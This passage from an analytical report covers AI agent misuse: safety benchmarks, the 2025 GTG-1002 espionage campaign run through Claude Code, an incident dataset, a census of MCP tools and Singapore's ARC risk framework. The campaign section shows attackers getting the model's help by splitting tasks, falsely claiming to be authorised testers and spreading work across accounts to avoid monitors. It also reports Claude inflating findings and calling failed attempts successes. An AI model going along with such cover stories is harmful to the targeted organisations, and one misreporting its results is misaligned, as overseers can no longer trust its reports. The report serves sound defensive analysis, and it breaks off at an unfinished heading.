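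Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Under Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a developer first tests whether a model is capable of severe harm. If it is not, the developer can justify releasing it on that basis. If it is, the developer must show that the safeguards keep the risk tolerably low. *Position* (2026), a paper on capability control, argues for combining controls on the training data, the training process, and a deployed model's inputs, outputs and actions, since each kind of control fails in its own way when used alone.

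The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to do harm can fail when models are combined. The Llama model in the insecure-code test was nearly incapable until it had help from another model. The argument is stronger for the most capable model available, because there is no better model to help it, although tools and expert users can still extend what it can do.

The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that spotting misuse in an account's history is far easier than building safety into a model, because an analyst has hundreds of requests to go on. The developer is often the company best placed to do this, through the deployment layer. The experiments support Narayanan and Kapoor on the limits of refusal, but they also give some support to the view that developers have the most effective means of preventing misuse. In the Berkeley tests, most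 weak models did best when paired with the strongest Claude model, so that model's developer controls something the attacker needs. The developer can decide who gets access and monitor what they do, but it loses both abilities if it releases the model's weights.

Critics still think safety work focuses too much on the model. *The Conscience Fallacy* (November 2026) argues that current practice "makes the model secure, not the system safe". It mainly criticizes developers' focus on models that might act against their makers, but the criticism applies equally to misuse tests that examine one model at a time.

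### Benchmarks for whole agents

AgentHarm, released in 2024, was an early attempt to test misuse of agents rather than chatbots. It has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and cybercrime, and each task requires two to eight simulated tools. A model does well by refusing. An agent that complies gets the full harm score only if it also completes the steps competently, so the benchmark separates willingness from ability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o completed 48% to 55% of the harmful tasks without a jailbreak and 73% with one.

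Most newer models do far better. When Li and colleagues ran 50 of the tasks on models from 2026, GPT-5.4 had an unsafe score of 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6%, although Grok 4.20 scored 74%. The low scores are for tests in which the user gives the model the whole harmful task at once. DecompBench's agents also refused most tasks given whole, but completed about half of them when they were split into pieces.

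Li and colleagues reviewed 40 safety benchmarks for agents. Only four have misuse by the user as a main subject, and 24 measure safety without checking whether the agent is still useful, so an agent that refused everything would pass them. The team then ran 12 models on AgentHarm, on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which test hijacking, and on ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a target. On all four, higher scores are worse.

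| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

The rankings did not agree. Their Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement, was 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25.

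Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because refusing a criminal and ignoring a planted instruction are separate abilities. InjecAgent also contributed little to the comparison, because ten of the twelve models scored zero on it. More troubling, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the worst possible score on one hijacking benchmark and the best possible score on the other. The review can't settle whether misuse benchmarks agree, since AgentHarm was the only one it included. Li and colleagues want the field to adopt a common set of eight to ten benchmarks and to report, alongside an agent's safety score, how often it refuses harmless work.

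## The 2025 espionage campaign run through a general coding agent

In September 2025, hackers attacked real organisations using much the same approach as the simulated experiments with divided tasks, and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code did most of the hands-on work. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and published its findings in November as *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). This report remains the main source for the case because most of the evidence is in the company's own records.

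Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in what Anthropic calls a "handful" of cases. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as scanning systems, writing code to exploit flaws and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack, according to Anthropic's online summary.

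### From target to stolen data

The group wrote its own framework, a layer of agent software around Claude Code that assigned tasks, tracked progress and combined the results. An operator entered a target and started the framework, which could work on several targets at once. Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and started the run |
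| Reconnaissance | Mapped each target's systems and looked for valuable ones | Reviewed the findings |
| Finding a way in | Looked for flaws, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Approved the use of stolen logins |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
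| Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

In one sample sequence, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw and using it to get in, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on the review. Logan Graham, head of the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, testified to Congress about the case in December 2025. In the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he gives a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator.

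These figures cover the framework's operation but not the work of building it, which people did. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building it "the hardest part of this entire system." The 80% to 90% figure therefore probably overstates Claude's share of the whole project, although the group could reuse the framework against about 30 targets.

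Like the agent in the six-stage biology calculation, Claude helped at nearly every stage, but the people it helped already knew how to hack. They mainly gained speed and labour. Klein said the operator could "scale themselves fairly dramatically", which is different from giving a beginner a new skill.

### Ordinary tools in an unusual chain

Claude Code is a general coding agent that programmers use every day. Most of the other parts of the group's system were open-source security tools, including network scanners, password crackers and programs for testing databases. The group connected them to Claude through servers that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that agents also use for ordinary tasks such as searching for flights. According to Anthropic, the group's custom work went into integrating these parts and added no new hacking capability.

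Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques and that defenders use many of the same tools. The research organisation MITRE catalogues hackers' methods. Its entry for the case, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, matches each of the group's actions to a technique in the catalogue.

A list of the campaign's separate tools would have raised little alarm, because a security firm might have a coding assistant, a network scanner and a password cracker on a single laptop. A skilled team could have used the scanner and the password cracker by hand. Linking the tools through Claude removed most of the labour, because Claude could read one tool's output, interpret it and choose the next tool without waiting for a person.

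### What each layer could see

The model received technical tasks one at a time, and Anthropic says each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". System administrators often need to know which services are running on a server or which accounts have the most privileges, so a request for either does not by itself indicate a crime.

That explanation fits the early phases better than the later ones, when Claude also sorted stolen data by intelligence value and wrote up the progress of whole attacks. Those tasks are harder to mistake for routine administration, and an agent that documents an attack has much of its context. Dividing the work can't fully explain Claude's cooperation at that point, so the group's cover story probably mattered more.

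The attackers' own agent software contained the complete plan. It recorded which phase each attack had reached, carried results from one session to the next, and paused at approval points for the hacker's consent.

The tools received the least information about the campaign. A scanner takes an address and returns a list of what it finds there. The group ran its tools on its own servers, so no outside operator could reject a call, and the volunteers who write open-source scanners don't learn who runs them.

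Deployment was the only layer where anyone but the attackers could connect the steps. Anthropic ran the model and could watch the traffic, but Graham testified that the group had spread the work over many accounts, each handling parts of attacks on different targets. One of Anthropic's automated detection systems prompted a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

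Deployment-layer monitoring stopped the campaign, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. The simulated attacks that were spread over many accounts posed the same difficulty for monitors that read one conversation at a time.

### The claim of authorised testing

Companies often pay specialists to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, a service called penetration testing. The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests.

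The users' claim to be authorized security testers was false, but it matched their requests, and a real tester's permission is in a contract that is never shown to the model. A stated purpose is easy to invent, so it is weak evidence in the cases where a provider most needs to tell real testers from attackers.

Ignoring stated purposes would also cause harm, because a model that refused every request resembling an attack would be of little use to honest testers. Some already complain about this. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can" and asked why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90% of the time.

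Anthropic's figure of 80% to 90% was Claude's share of the work, though, and its report doesn't include how often Claude agreed to requests. Claude may have refused the group many times before it complied. Tentler's broader complaint is still valid, since a model that relies on a user's explanation can refuse an honest tester who explains badly and help a criminal who explains well.

A provider can better judge a user's claim to be a security tester when it can compare the claim with the user's conduct. Testers normally work for a client who has agreed to the test, and they have little reason to sort the client's secrets by intelligence value. Breaking into organisations in several countries at once and keeping their data does not fit that description. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Each target knew whether it had hired testers and could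 have exposed the lie sooner, but nothing in the conversation required Claude or Anthropic to ask.

### Invented findings

Claude made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained logins that turned out not to work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Graham added that Claude sometimes reported failed attempts as successes.

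The operators therefore had to check every claimed result. Some checks are quick, since a bad password fails when someone tries it, but deciding whether a document is really secret takes a person who understands the target. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude did not move from listing a target's systems to testing them until a person had reviewed the list. The approval points therefore let the operators catch errors as well as decide which risks to take.

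Checking also limits how many attacks one person can run. An operator who needs 20 minutes to review every two hours of Claude's work can supervise six attacks at once. If doubtful findings lengthen the review to an hour, the number falls to two. These figures are illustrative. Anthropic has not said how much time operators lost to the errors or whether the errors caused any of the failed intrusions.

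Attackers differ in how much unreliability they can tolerate. *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* (Uren, 2025) argues that an unreliable agent still suits ransomware gangs and states that steal commercial secrets widely, because they can move on to another victim after a mistake. An intelligence agency with a single well-guarded target has much more to lose if an agent's mistake exposes the operation. By that reasoning, agents will first increase the number of broad attacks on ordinary organisations.

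### Doubts about the evidence

Many security researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's report. Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt" in a post included in heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file signatures that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Without them, outsiders could neither check the account nor use it to find further victims. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This helps those partners defend themselves, but everyone else still has to trust Anthropic's account.

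Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had accelerated, which ones ordinary software could have done, how often people had to intervene, and how reliable Claude's output was. The report's sample sequences and Graham's testimony partly answer these questions, but the 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and the report doesn't explain how the company counted a unit of work.

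The speed of the operation is weak evidence of how many decisions Claude made for itself, though the report treats it as proof that Claude was acting autonomously. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, which was roughly a thousand times too high, and corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. The corrected rate rules out a person typing each request, but an ordinary script could send requests just as fast.

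The attribution to China also rests mainly on evidence that Anthropic has kept private. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and a choice of targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Working hours alone would be weak evidence because anyone can imitate them. MITRE uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus". A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said the country does not support hacking.

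Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American service when it could build its own. Saade suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington, but this is hard to reconcile with the great lengths the group went to to hide its activity. Graham gave a simpler explanation in testimony, that the group used Claude because American models were the best available. Graham was using the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, so Anthropic had a policy interest in that explanation.

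### Whether the campaign was new

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Anthropic does not dispute that the tools were ordinary. Uren replied that the framework was the innovation, and that the campaign looked like a research project on how to use AI for espionage. If so, familiar tools were the natural choice, since the group was testing a way of organising the work.

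CyberScoop reports that researchers at New York University built a framework similar to GTG-1002's earlier in 2025 and used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. GTG-1002's campaign seems to have been the first publicly known case of a state-backed group using such a framework successfully against real targets.

Beaumont is right that a well-defended organisation could have detected the individual steps. But the number of attackers has always depended partly on the supply of skilled people, and known techniques become more dangerous when one operator can use them against many organisations at once.

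### How typical the case is

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that the 2025 campaign's way of operating had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including state services, criminals and individuals acting alone. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI directed or carried out the work, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

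One group, whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage, set up agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it if they had. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In a criminal attack, a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group used AI agents to do nearly all of the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

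Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable ones. It also sees only how people use its own models. A broader source is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public dataset of reported attacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or credible evidence suggests they did. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, compiles it. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), he says the aim was to find out how much attackers really use AI.

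By 17 November 2026, the dataset contained 289 reports.

| Year | Reports | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

"Attack work" means that AI ran at least part of the attack, by itself or semi-autonomously. In the other 197 reports, it only assisted a person. Many of those cases have little to do with agents, such as a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping or a false face on a video call. A campaign like GTG-1002's was therefore unusual in 2025, even among attacks known to involve AI. By 2026, AI did attack work in nearly half of the reported cases. However, it acted entirely on its own in only 25 of all 289 reports.

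Miessler grades 289 cases by the evidence that attackers used AI. A case is "confirmed" (146) if the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says attackers used AI and has evidence such as usage records. It is "strong" (110) if a credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from traces, such as code that looks machine-written. The remaining 33 are "suspected" because the evidence is thin, second-hand or only the attacker's own claim. Anthropic's statement about its own records would be enough for a case to count as "confirmed", even if nobody independent had checked them. Only 57 of the cases have reports from two or more independent publishers.

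The dataset counts published reports, so it omits attacks that nobody noticed or wrote about. A single announcement can also add several entries. For example, all five entries for February 2024 come from a joint disclosure by OpenAI and Microsoft about state-linked groups using ChatGPT. Miessler built the site over a few weeks in late 2026, so its coverage of earlier years is retrospective and may be less complete. Miessler admits to missing some incidents and getting others wrong.

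These problems make the rise from 80 reports to 177 a poor measure of growth in attacks. The change in AI's role is somewhat harder to dismiss. In 2025, the dataset had 13 reports of AI doing attack work and 67 of AI assisting a person, compared with 79 and 98 in 2026. If the real mix of attacks had not changed, publishers would have had to become about four times as likely to report attacks in which AI did some of the work, relative to those in which it only assisted. Some shift is plausible, since a phishing email polished by a chatbot is no longer newsworthy. But a fourfold shift seems large, and Anthropic's investigations also point to a real change.

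Nobody can calculate what share of all hacking these counts represent, because the total is uncertain too. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that better detection, changing disclosure rules and incomplete records prevent a definitive count. The available measures also show different trends. The US government's list of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited gained 246 entries by the end of September 2026, one more than in all of 2025. But a count of data breaches by the nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse fell by about 10% in the first half of the year.

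## A census of 177,000 tools published for agents

Reports of attacks reveal misuse only after it has happened, but governments can look for risks earlier by examining the tools that developers publish for agents. Stein, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, catalogued 177,436 such tools released between November 2024 and February 2026. The catalogue shows what these tools can do, but it covers only public tools that use MCP.

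### Collecting and classifying the tools

One MCP server usually offers several tools. Stein collected candidate servers from GitHub, where most developers publish them, and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. The GitHub search covered projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, which is a user's bookmark. Stein then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove documentation and unrelated code, and dropped servers whose descriptions did not clearly define any tools. These steps cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers, with an average of about nine tools each.

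Claude also did most of the classifying. It labelled each tool by its direct impact, using categories from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Perception tools read data, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools analyse data or plan. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by sending cryptocurrency.

Claude labelled whole servers as narrow or general, because a server's tools usually all work in the same environment. A narrow server connects to something with fixed limits, such as one company's booking system, while a general one gives access to the web or an entire computer.

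Stein classified the tools by task domain using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists 18,796 work tasks. The full list is too long for a model to read at once, so Claude first chose one of 12 broad domains for each tool, then a cluster within it, then a single task. The narrower choices were less reliable, and Stein's results rely mainly on the 12 domains.

The stakes scores also come from O\*NET, and are based on workers' answers about how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and money. Stein matched each tool to an occupation and gave the tool that occupation's score from 0 to 100, counting scores above 75 as high stakes.

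To test Claude's labels, people with advanced degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing its answers. They agreed with Claude on 81% of the direct-impact labels, 74% of the task domains and 72% of the narrow-or-general labels. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.7 for the direct-impact labels but only 0.3 for the narrow-or-general labels. The narrow-or-general labels are the least reliable of the three and matter most for misuse.

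### What developers publish and what they install

Stein estimated use from downloads on npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 of the servers had download data. The table compares each category's share of published tools with its share of downloads over the whole period.

| Category | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 51% | 32% |
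| Reasoning | 13% | 3% |
| Action | 36% | 65% |
| Narrow environment | 86% | 55% |
| General environment | 14% | 45% |

General tools made up about one in seven published tools but nearly half of downloads. Their share of monthly downloads grew from 41% to 50%. Counting published servers alone would not show this change, because general servers stayed at around 21% of the total.

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of monthly downloads. The early part of the rise came from tools for particular programs, and the later part came from tools that control browsers and whole computers, such as Microsoft's browser server, Playwright. Among servers from registered companies, the action share rose even more, from 21% to 71%. Action tools and general-purpose servers overlap heavily, since 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers included the ability to act.

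Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools, and servers mainly for this work received 90% of downloads. Business, finance and customer service came second, with 18% of the tools but only about 5% of downloads.

Agents helped write many of the tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for traces such as a code change that lists Claude Code as co-author. Code copied from a chatbot leaves no such trace, so the true share is probably higher.

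### A trial with the Bank of England

Stein tested the method on payments in a project with the Bank of England. Financial authorities wanted early signs of agents moving money on their own, especially in cryptocurrency, where transfers are hard to reverse. Claude graded each server's payment abilities from 0 to 4. A server that only displays past payments gets a 1, and one that creates a payment request gets a 2. A server that pays through a company such as Stripe or PayPal gets a 3, and one that sends money directly, for example from a cryptocurrency wallet, gets a 4.

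The number of servers with payment tools rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of tools grew 36-fold over the same period, which suggests that payment tools mostly grew along with everything else, though the comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools. Stein also found more action tools for high-stakes financial jobs than the overall relationship between stakes and tool numbers would predict, but that relationship explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations.

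The case for watching public tools is that they appear early. A server for Coinbase's cryptocurrency wallet was on GitHub in January 2025, three months before the official version, and an unofficial Google Calendar server was there four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude. Both examples were picked with hindsight, and Stein doesn't say how many tools on GitHub were never followed by an official one. A regulator would need that number to judge how often such a signal is a false alarm.

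The supply of payment tools also seems to be well ahead of their use. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that consumers and merchants had so far mostly used agents for recommendations, while people still made the payments.

Stein proposes using the counts to decide whom to interview and what usage data to request. The Bank of England told Parliament in April 2026 that its Financial Policy Committee had asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) confirmed in July that staff were studying both. For trading, the Bank asked whether regulators have the "visibility, indicators, and intervention mechanisms" to contain what many agents might do together.

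### Why general tools make the list less useful

A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has, in Stein's words, "a clear risk profile". It can send money to the wrong person or send too much, and a user can guard against this by capping the amount or blocking the tool. A browser tool can download a file the user needs or malware, and its entry in the inventory is the same either way.

One of the worked examples in Stein's instructions to Claude is Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run any command on a computer and read or write its files. It scores 0 for payments because it is "not payment focused". That description is fair, but an agent with this server could write and run a script that sends cryptocurrency if the computer holds the key to a wallet. The count of 1,578 payment servers therefore leaves out some of the most flexible ways for an agent to pay.

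Task domains have the same problem, because each tool is assigned only one. A browser tool is probably classified as IT even if people use it to book hotels. Stein compares the downloads with studies of how people use particular AI products, including Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity. Computer and mathematical work made up 30% of Comet queries but 92% of the downloads in Stein's data. Comet's less technical audience must explain part of the gap. Still, the 92% partly reflects what kind of software the tools are, which makes it a weaker measure of what people do with them.

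This makes it harder to turn an inventory into usage restrictions. Claude Code's settings can permanently allow or block a narrow tool, but a potentially risky general tool needs a person to review what the agent is doing with it. Stein expects that review to become arduous as general tools spread. Suggested remedies include making permission depend on the context of each call and requiring a person to authenticate consequential actions such as large transfers.

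Stein also suggests tracking the skills that users add to agents, because a skill for filing taxes reveals more about an agent's purpose than the browser it runs in does. This should help track ordinary business use, but it is less promising for misuse, since a criminal has no reason to publish a workflow.

A regulator could instead monitor the point where an agent's action takes effect. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, notes that banks and card networks must already monitor and restrict illegal payments, and that cutting off an agent's access to them could work as a "kill switch". A card payment goes through the card network whether the agent uses a dedicated payment tool or types the number into a web page, so the tool's generality matters much less there. But direct cryptocurrency transfers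 can bypass those networks, and the Institute's summary of Stein's study reports a notable concentration of cryptocurrency tools among the payment servers.

### Gaps in the data

Private tools are the biggest omission. Companies build tools for their own staff, and chatbots come with connectors that nobody downloads from a public registry. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, ran its own MCP servers, which a search of public projects would miss unless the group had published them. Agents may also come to write a tool for a single job and then discard it, and Stein concedes that the method "will cease to be useful" if agents build their own tools as needed.

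A census of MCP also leaves out other standards. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026) lists three separate protocols for agent payments, including Google's AP2.

Downloads are a loose measure of use. Setting up the same agent on each new virtual machine can add a download, while a remote server that answers thousands of calls may add none. Stein also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose a search server with one tool and a browser server with 20 action tools each get 100 downloads. Half of the installations are for searching, but this method counts 2,000 of the 2,100 "uses", or 95%, as actions. The rise of large browser servers could therefore have exaggerated the growth in action tools.

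The top 13 servers account for 79% of downloads on npm, so one wrong label on a popular server could shift a trend. A person could check the labels on all 13 by hand, which would remove much of the doubt about their accuracy.

The stakes ratings are the weakest part of the classification because they are based on occupations rather than on what each tool does. Stein notes that medical tools receive the high score of a medical occupation, even though they tend to process images and do not authorise prescriptions. The ratings can also be too low. Computer administration is rated as medium stakes, but agents with access to live databases have deleted them.

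### Newer and larger counts

Three later studies found many more tools. Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*, combined directories, package registries and code searches. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, extracted tools from the source code of servers on 17 marketplaces. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, were looking for advertising in tool results and asked every remote server they could find which tools it offered.

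| Study | Date | Servers | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | February 2026 | 19,388 | 177,436 |
| Tounoussi and colleagues | June 2026 | 78,302 candidates | 284,845 records |
| Tang and colleagues | October 2026 | 110,482 | 1,328,233 |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | November 2026 | 98,542 | 1,179,788 |

These figures don't form a growth curve because the studies counted tools differently. Stein left out projects without a star, while Tang and colleagues included them and found tools that a project's description might never mention. *MCP-Eco* also records some tools twice, once as a directory advertised them and once as the researchers observed them.

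Many published servers also don't work. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that only 48.8% of 400 servers picked at random from a registry completed the opening exchange with an agent. Most of the others never started.

The November study by Pouryousef and colleagues gives some idea of how much is out of public view. They found 101,363 remote addresses that would list their tools to anyone and 159,724 that required credentials, so more servers were closed than open even among those outsiders can locate. Company registries hidden from outsiders would add to the closed total.

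Tang and colleagues put 85% of tools outside software development, which seems to contradict Stein's figure of 67% for software and IT. Much of the difference is probably because Stein groups all IT work into one broad domain, whereas Tang and colleagues separate software development from infrastructure, data, the web and AI. A regulator trying to find out whether agents have spread beyond programmers could draw opposite conclusions from the two studies.

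Tang and colleagues' most useful finding for regulators is how many tools have substitutes. They grouped tools that do the same job, such as the 18 that send an email through Gmail. By their count, 98.5% of the tools they could classify had at least one alternative and 74% had 20 or more. Removing one dangerous tool would therefore usually achieve little. Gmail itself is a better place for a restriction, since all 18 tools have to go through it.

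### What a regulator could decide

Data like Stein's is good enough for deciding what to investigate. A financial regulator could see that cryptocurrency tools were multiplying, find the few servers with most of the downloads and question the companies behind them. It could also watch for a narrow tool with obvious criminal uses, such as one for guessing passwords, and warn likely targets if downloads rose sharply.

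The regulator could not use the same data to find out how many payments the agents had made, how much money they had moved or whether the users were honest. Nor could it reliably estimate how much of the activity was in Britain, because the location data comes only from PyPI and covers only 528 servers. To set a limit on the size of agent payments, or to judge whether an existing limit was working, the regulator would need records from banks, payment companies or the firms that run the agents.

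For general tools, the regulator would have little basis for a rule about the tool itself. Banning browser control because fraudsters use it would also stop much ordinary work, and the download figures do not separate fraudulent use from ordinary use. An organisation that lists its own agents' tools, as Singapore's guidance recommends, is in a better position because it can also find out what each agent is for and which accounts it can reach.

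## Singapore's method of listing an agent's capabilities and setting limits from the list

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has published the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, a method for using a list of what an agent can do to set limits on its use. GovTech put the first version, *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, online in July 2025, and *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) later described a revised version in full. Singapore's national guidance for companies, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), refers readers to ARC for a longer list of safeguards.

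### From a capability to a safeguard

Khoo and colleagues trace an agent's risks to its components, its design and its capabilities. The components are a single agent's model, instructions, tools and memory. The design covers how agents work together, what each may access and how well people can monitor them. A capability is an action the system can carry out by itself, and ARC lists 13.

| Category | Capabilities |
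|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning, delegating to other agents, choosing tools |
| Interaction | Conversation, images and sound, official communication, business transactions, web access, control of a computer, other software interfaces |
| Operational | Running code, managing files and data, managing systems |

Every agent has components and a design, so the risks from those apply to all agents. A company adds the risks of a capability only if its agent has that capability, so simple agents require less work.

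Khoo and colleagues list capabilities instead of tools because tools are too numerous and change too fast. Several search tools do the same job, while one GitHub tool can both read proposed changes to a program and add new code. Tang and colleagues found that nearly every tool has a substitute, which supports this choice.

Suppose an office assistant has a tool that pays invoices. A company using ARC would go through these steps (the scores are invented).

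1. The company matches the tool to a capability, in this case business transactions.
2. It looks up that capability in ARC's register of 46 risks. One entry is that the agent makes transactions beyond its approval limits. Each entry links a source of risk to a failure and a resulting hazard, such as a data breach or fraud. The failure can be the agent's own error, manipulation by an outsider or a faulty tool.
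3. It scores the risk from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 to 5 for likelihood. A wrong payment might score 4 for impact and 3 for likelihood.
4. It compares the scores with thresholds that it has chosen. If both thresholds are 3, the risk is relevant.
5. It adopts the safeguards listed for that risk. For transactions, these include asking the user to confirm, or letting the agent only propose a payment that a separate program carries out.
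6. It decides whether it can accept the risk that remains.

The safeguards have three levels. Companies must adopt those at level 0, should adopt or adapt those at level 1, and should consider those at level 2 for high-risk systems.

Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two hypothetical agents. A research assistant that searches the web had 38 applicable risks. Thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood left 10 of them, which required 17 safeguards. An agent that builds web apps for people who can't program had 48 applicable risks. A more cautious company set both thresholds at 3, which left 25.

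The choice of thresholds can determine whether a risk gets any safeguard. Under the research assistant's thresholds, the invoice risk would be left off the list because its likelihood of 3 is below 4. A rare but ruinous event can also be left off, since a risk has to reach both the likelihood and impact thresholds. This is a serious weakness in assessing misuse, where the worst outcomes are often unlikely in any one deployment. A company could fix it by treating every risk with an impact of 5 as relevant.

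### Two other schemes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described two ways of classifying agent tools in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts. The first sorts tools by function into perception, reasoning and action, the categories Stein used for the census. The second sorts whole agents by what they can change and whether they work in a trusted environment.

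| Environment | Read only | Limited changes | Free changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Answering from stored documents | Using one application | Coding agent in a trusted project |
| Untrusted | Web research | Using a browser | Controlling a whole computer |

This grid partly accounts for combinations of tools. An agent that edits company files moves to a riskier square when it gains a web tool, even though the editing tool hasn't changed. But the grid has only six squares, and NIST attaches no safeguards to them.

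The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a record called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. ARC starts from what an agent can do, whereas this profile records what it may do in one workflow, so an agent with two jobs needs two profiles. The profile lists each action as permitted, conditional or prohibited. For actions with serious consequences, it also records whether they can be reversed and who must approve them. Giving the agent a new tool triggers a new review. *AI Agents in Action* adds that an agent can't pass on authority it doesn't have, and that a system as a whole can break the rules even if every part is certified.

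Nobody has shown that any of these schemes reduces harm. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that ARC has had "no empirical evaluation yet". The World Economic Forum says its profile is meant to lower risk, and NIST offers a vocabulary that it has not tested as a safeguard.

The company case studies in IMDA's guidance contain more evidence of savings than of safety. Dayos, an automation company, scored its IT support tickets by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the safest 60% of tickets without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and does not handle the riskiest 10%. Dayos says that replacing its old ticketing system with the agent saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rate. A proper test would give the same jobs and attacks to agents with and without the limits, then count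 the harm and the useful work that the limits prevented.

### An office assistant with 12 tools

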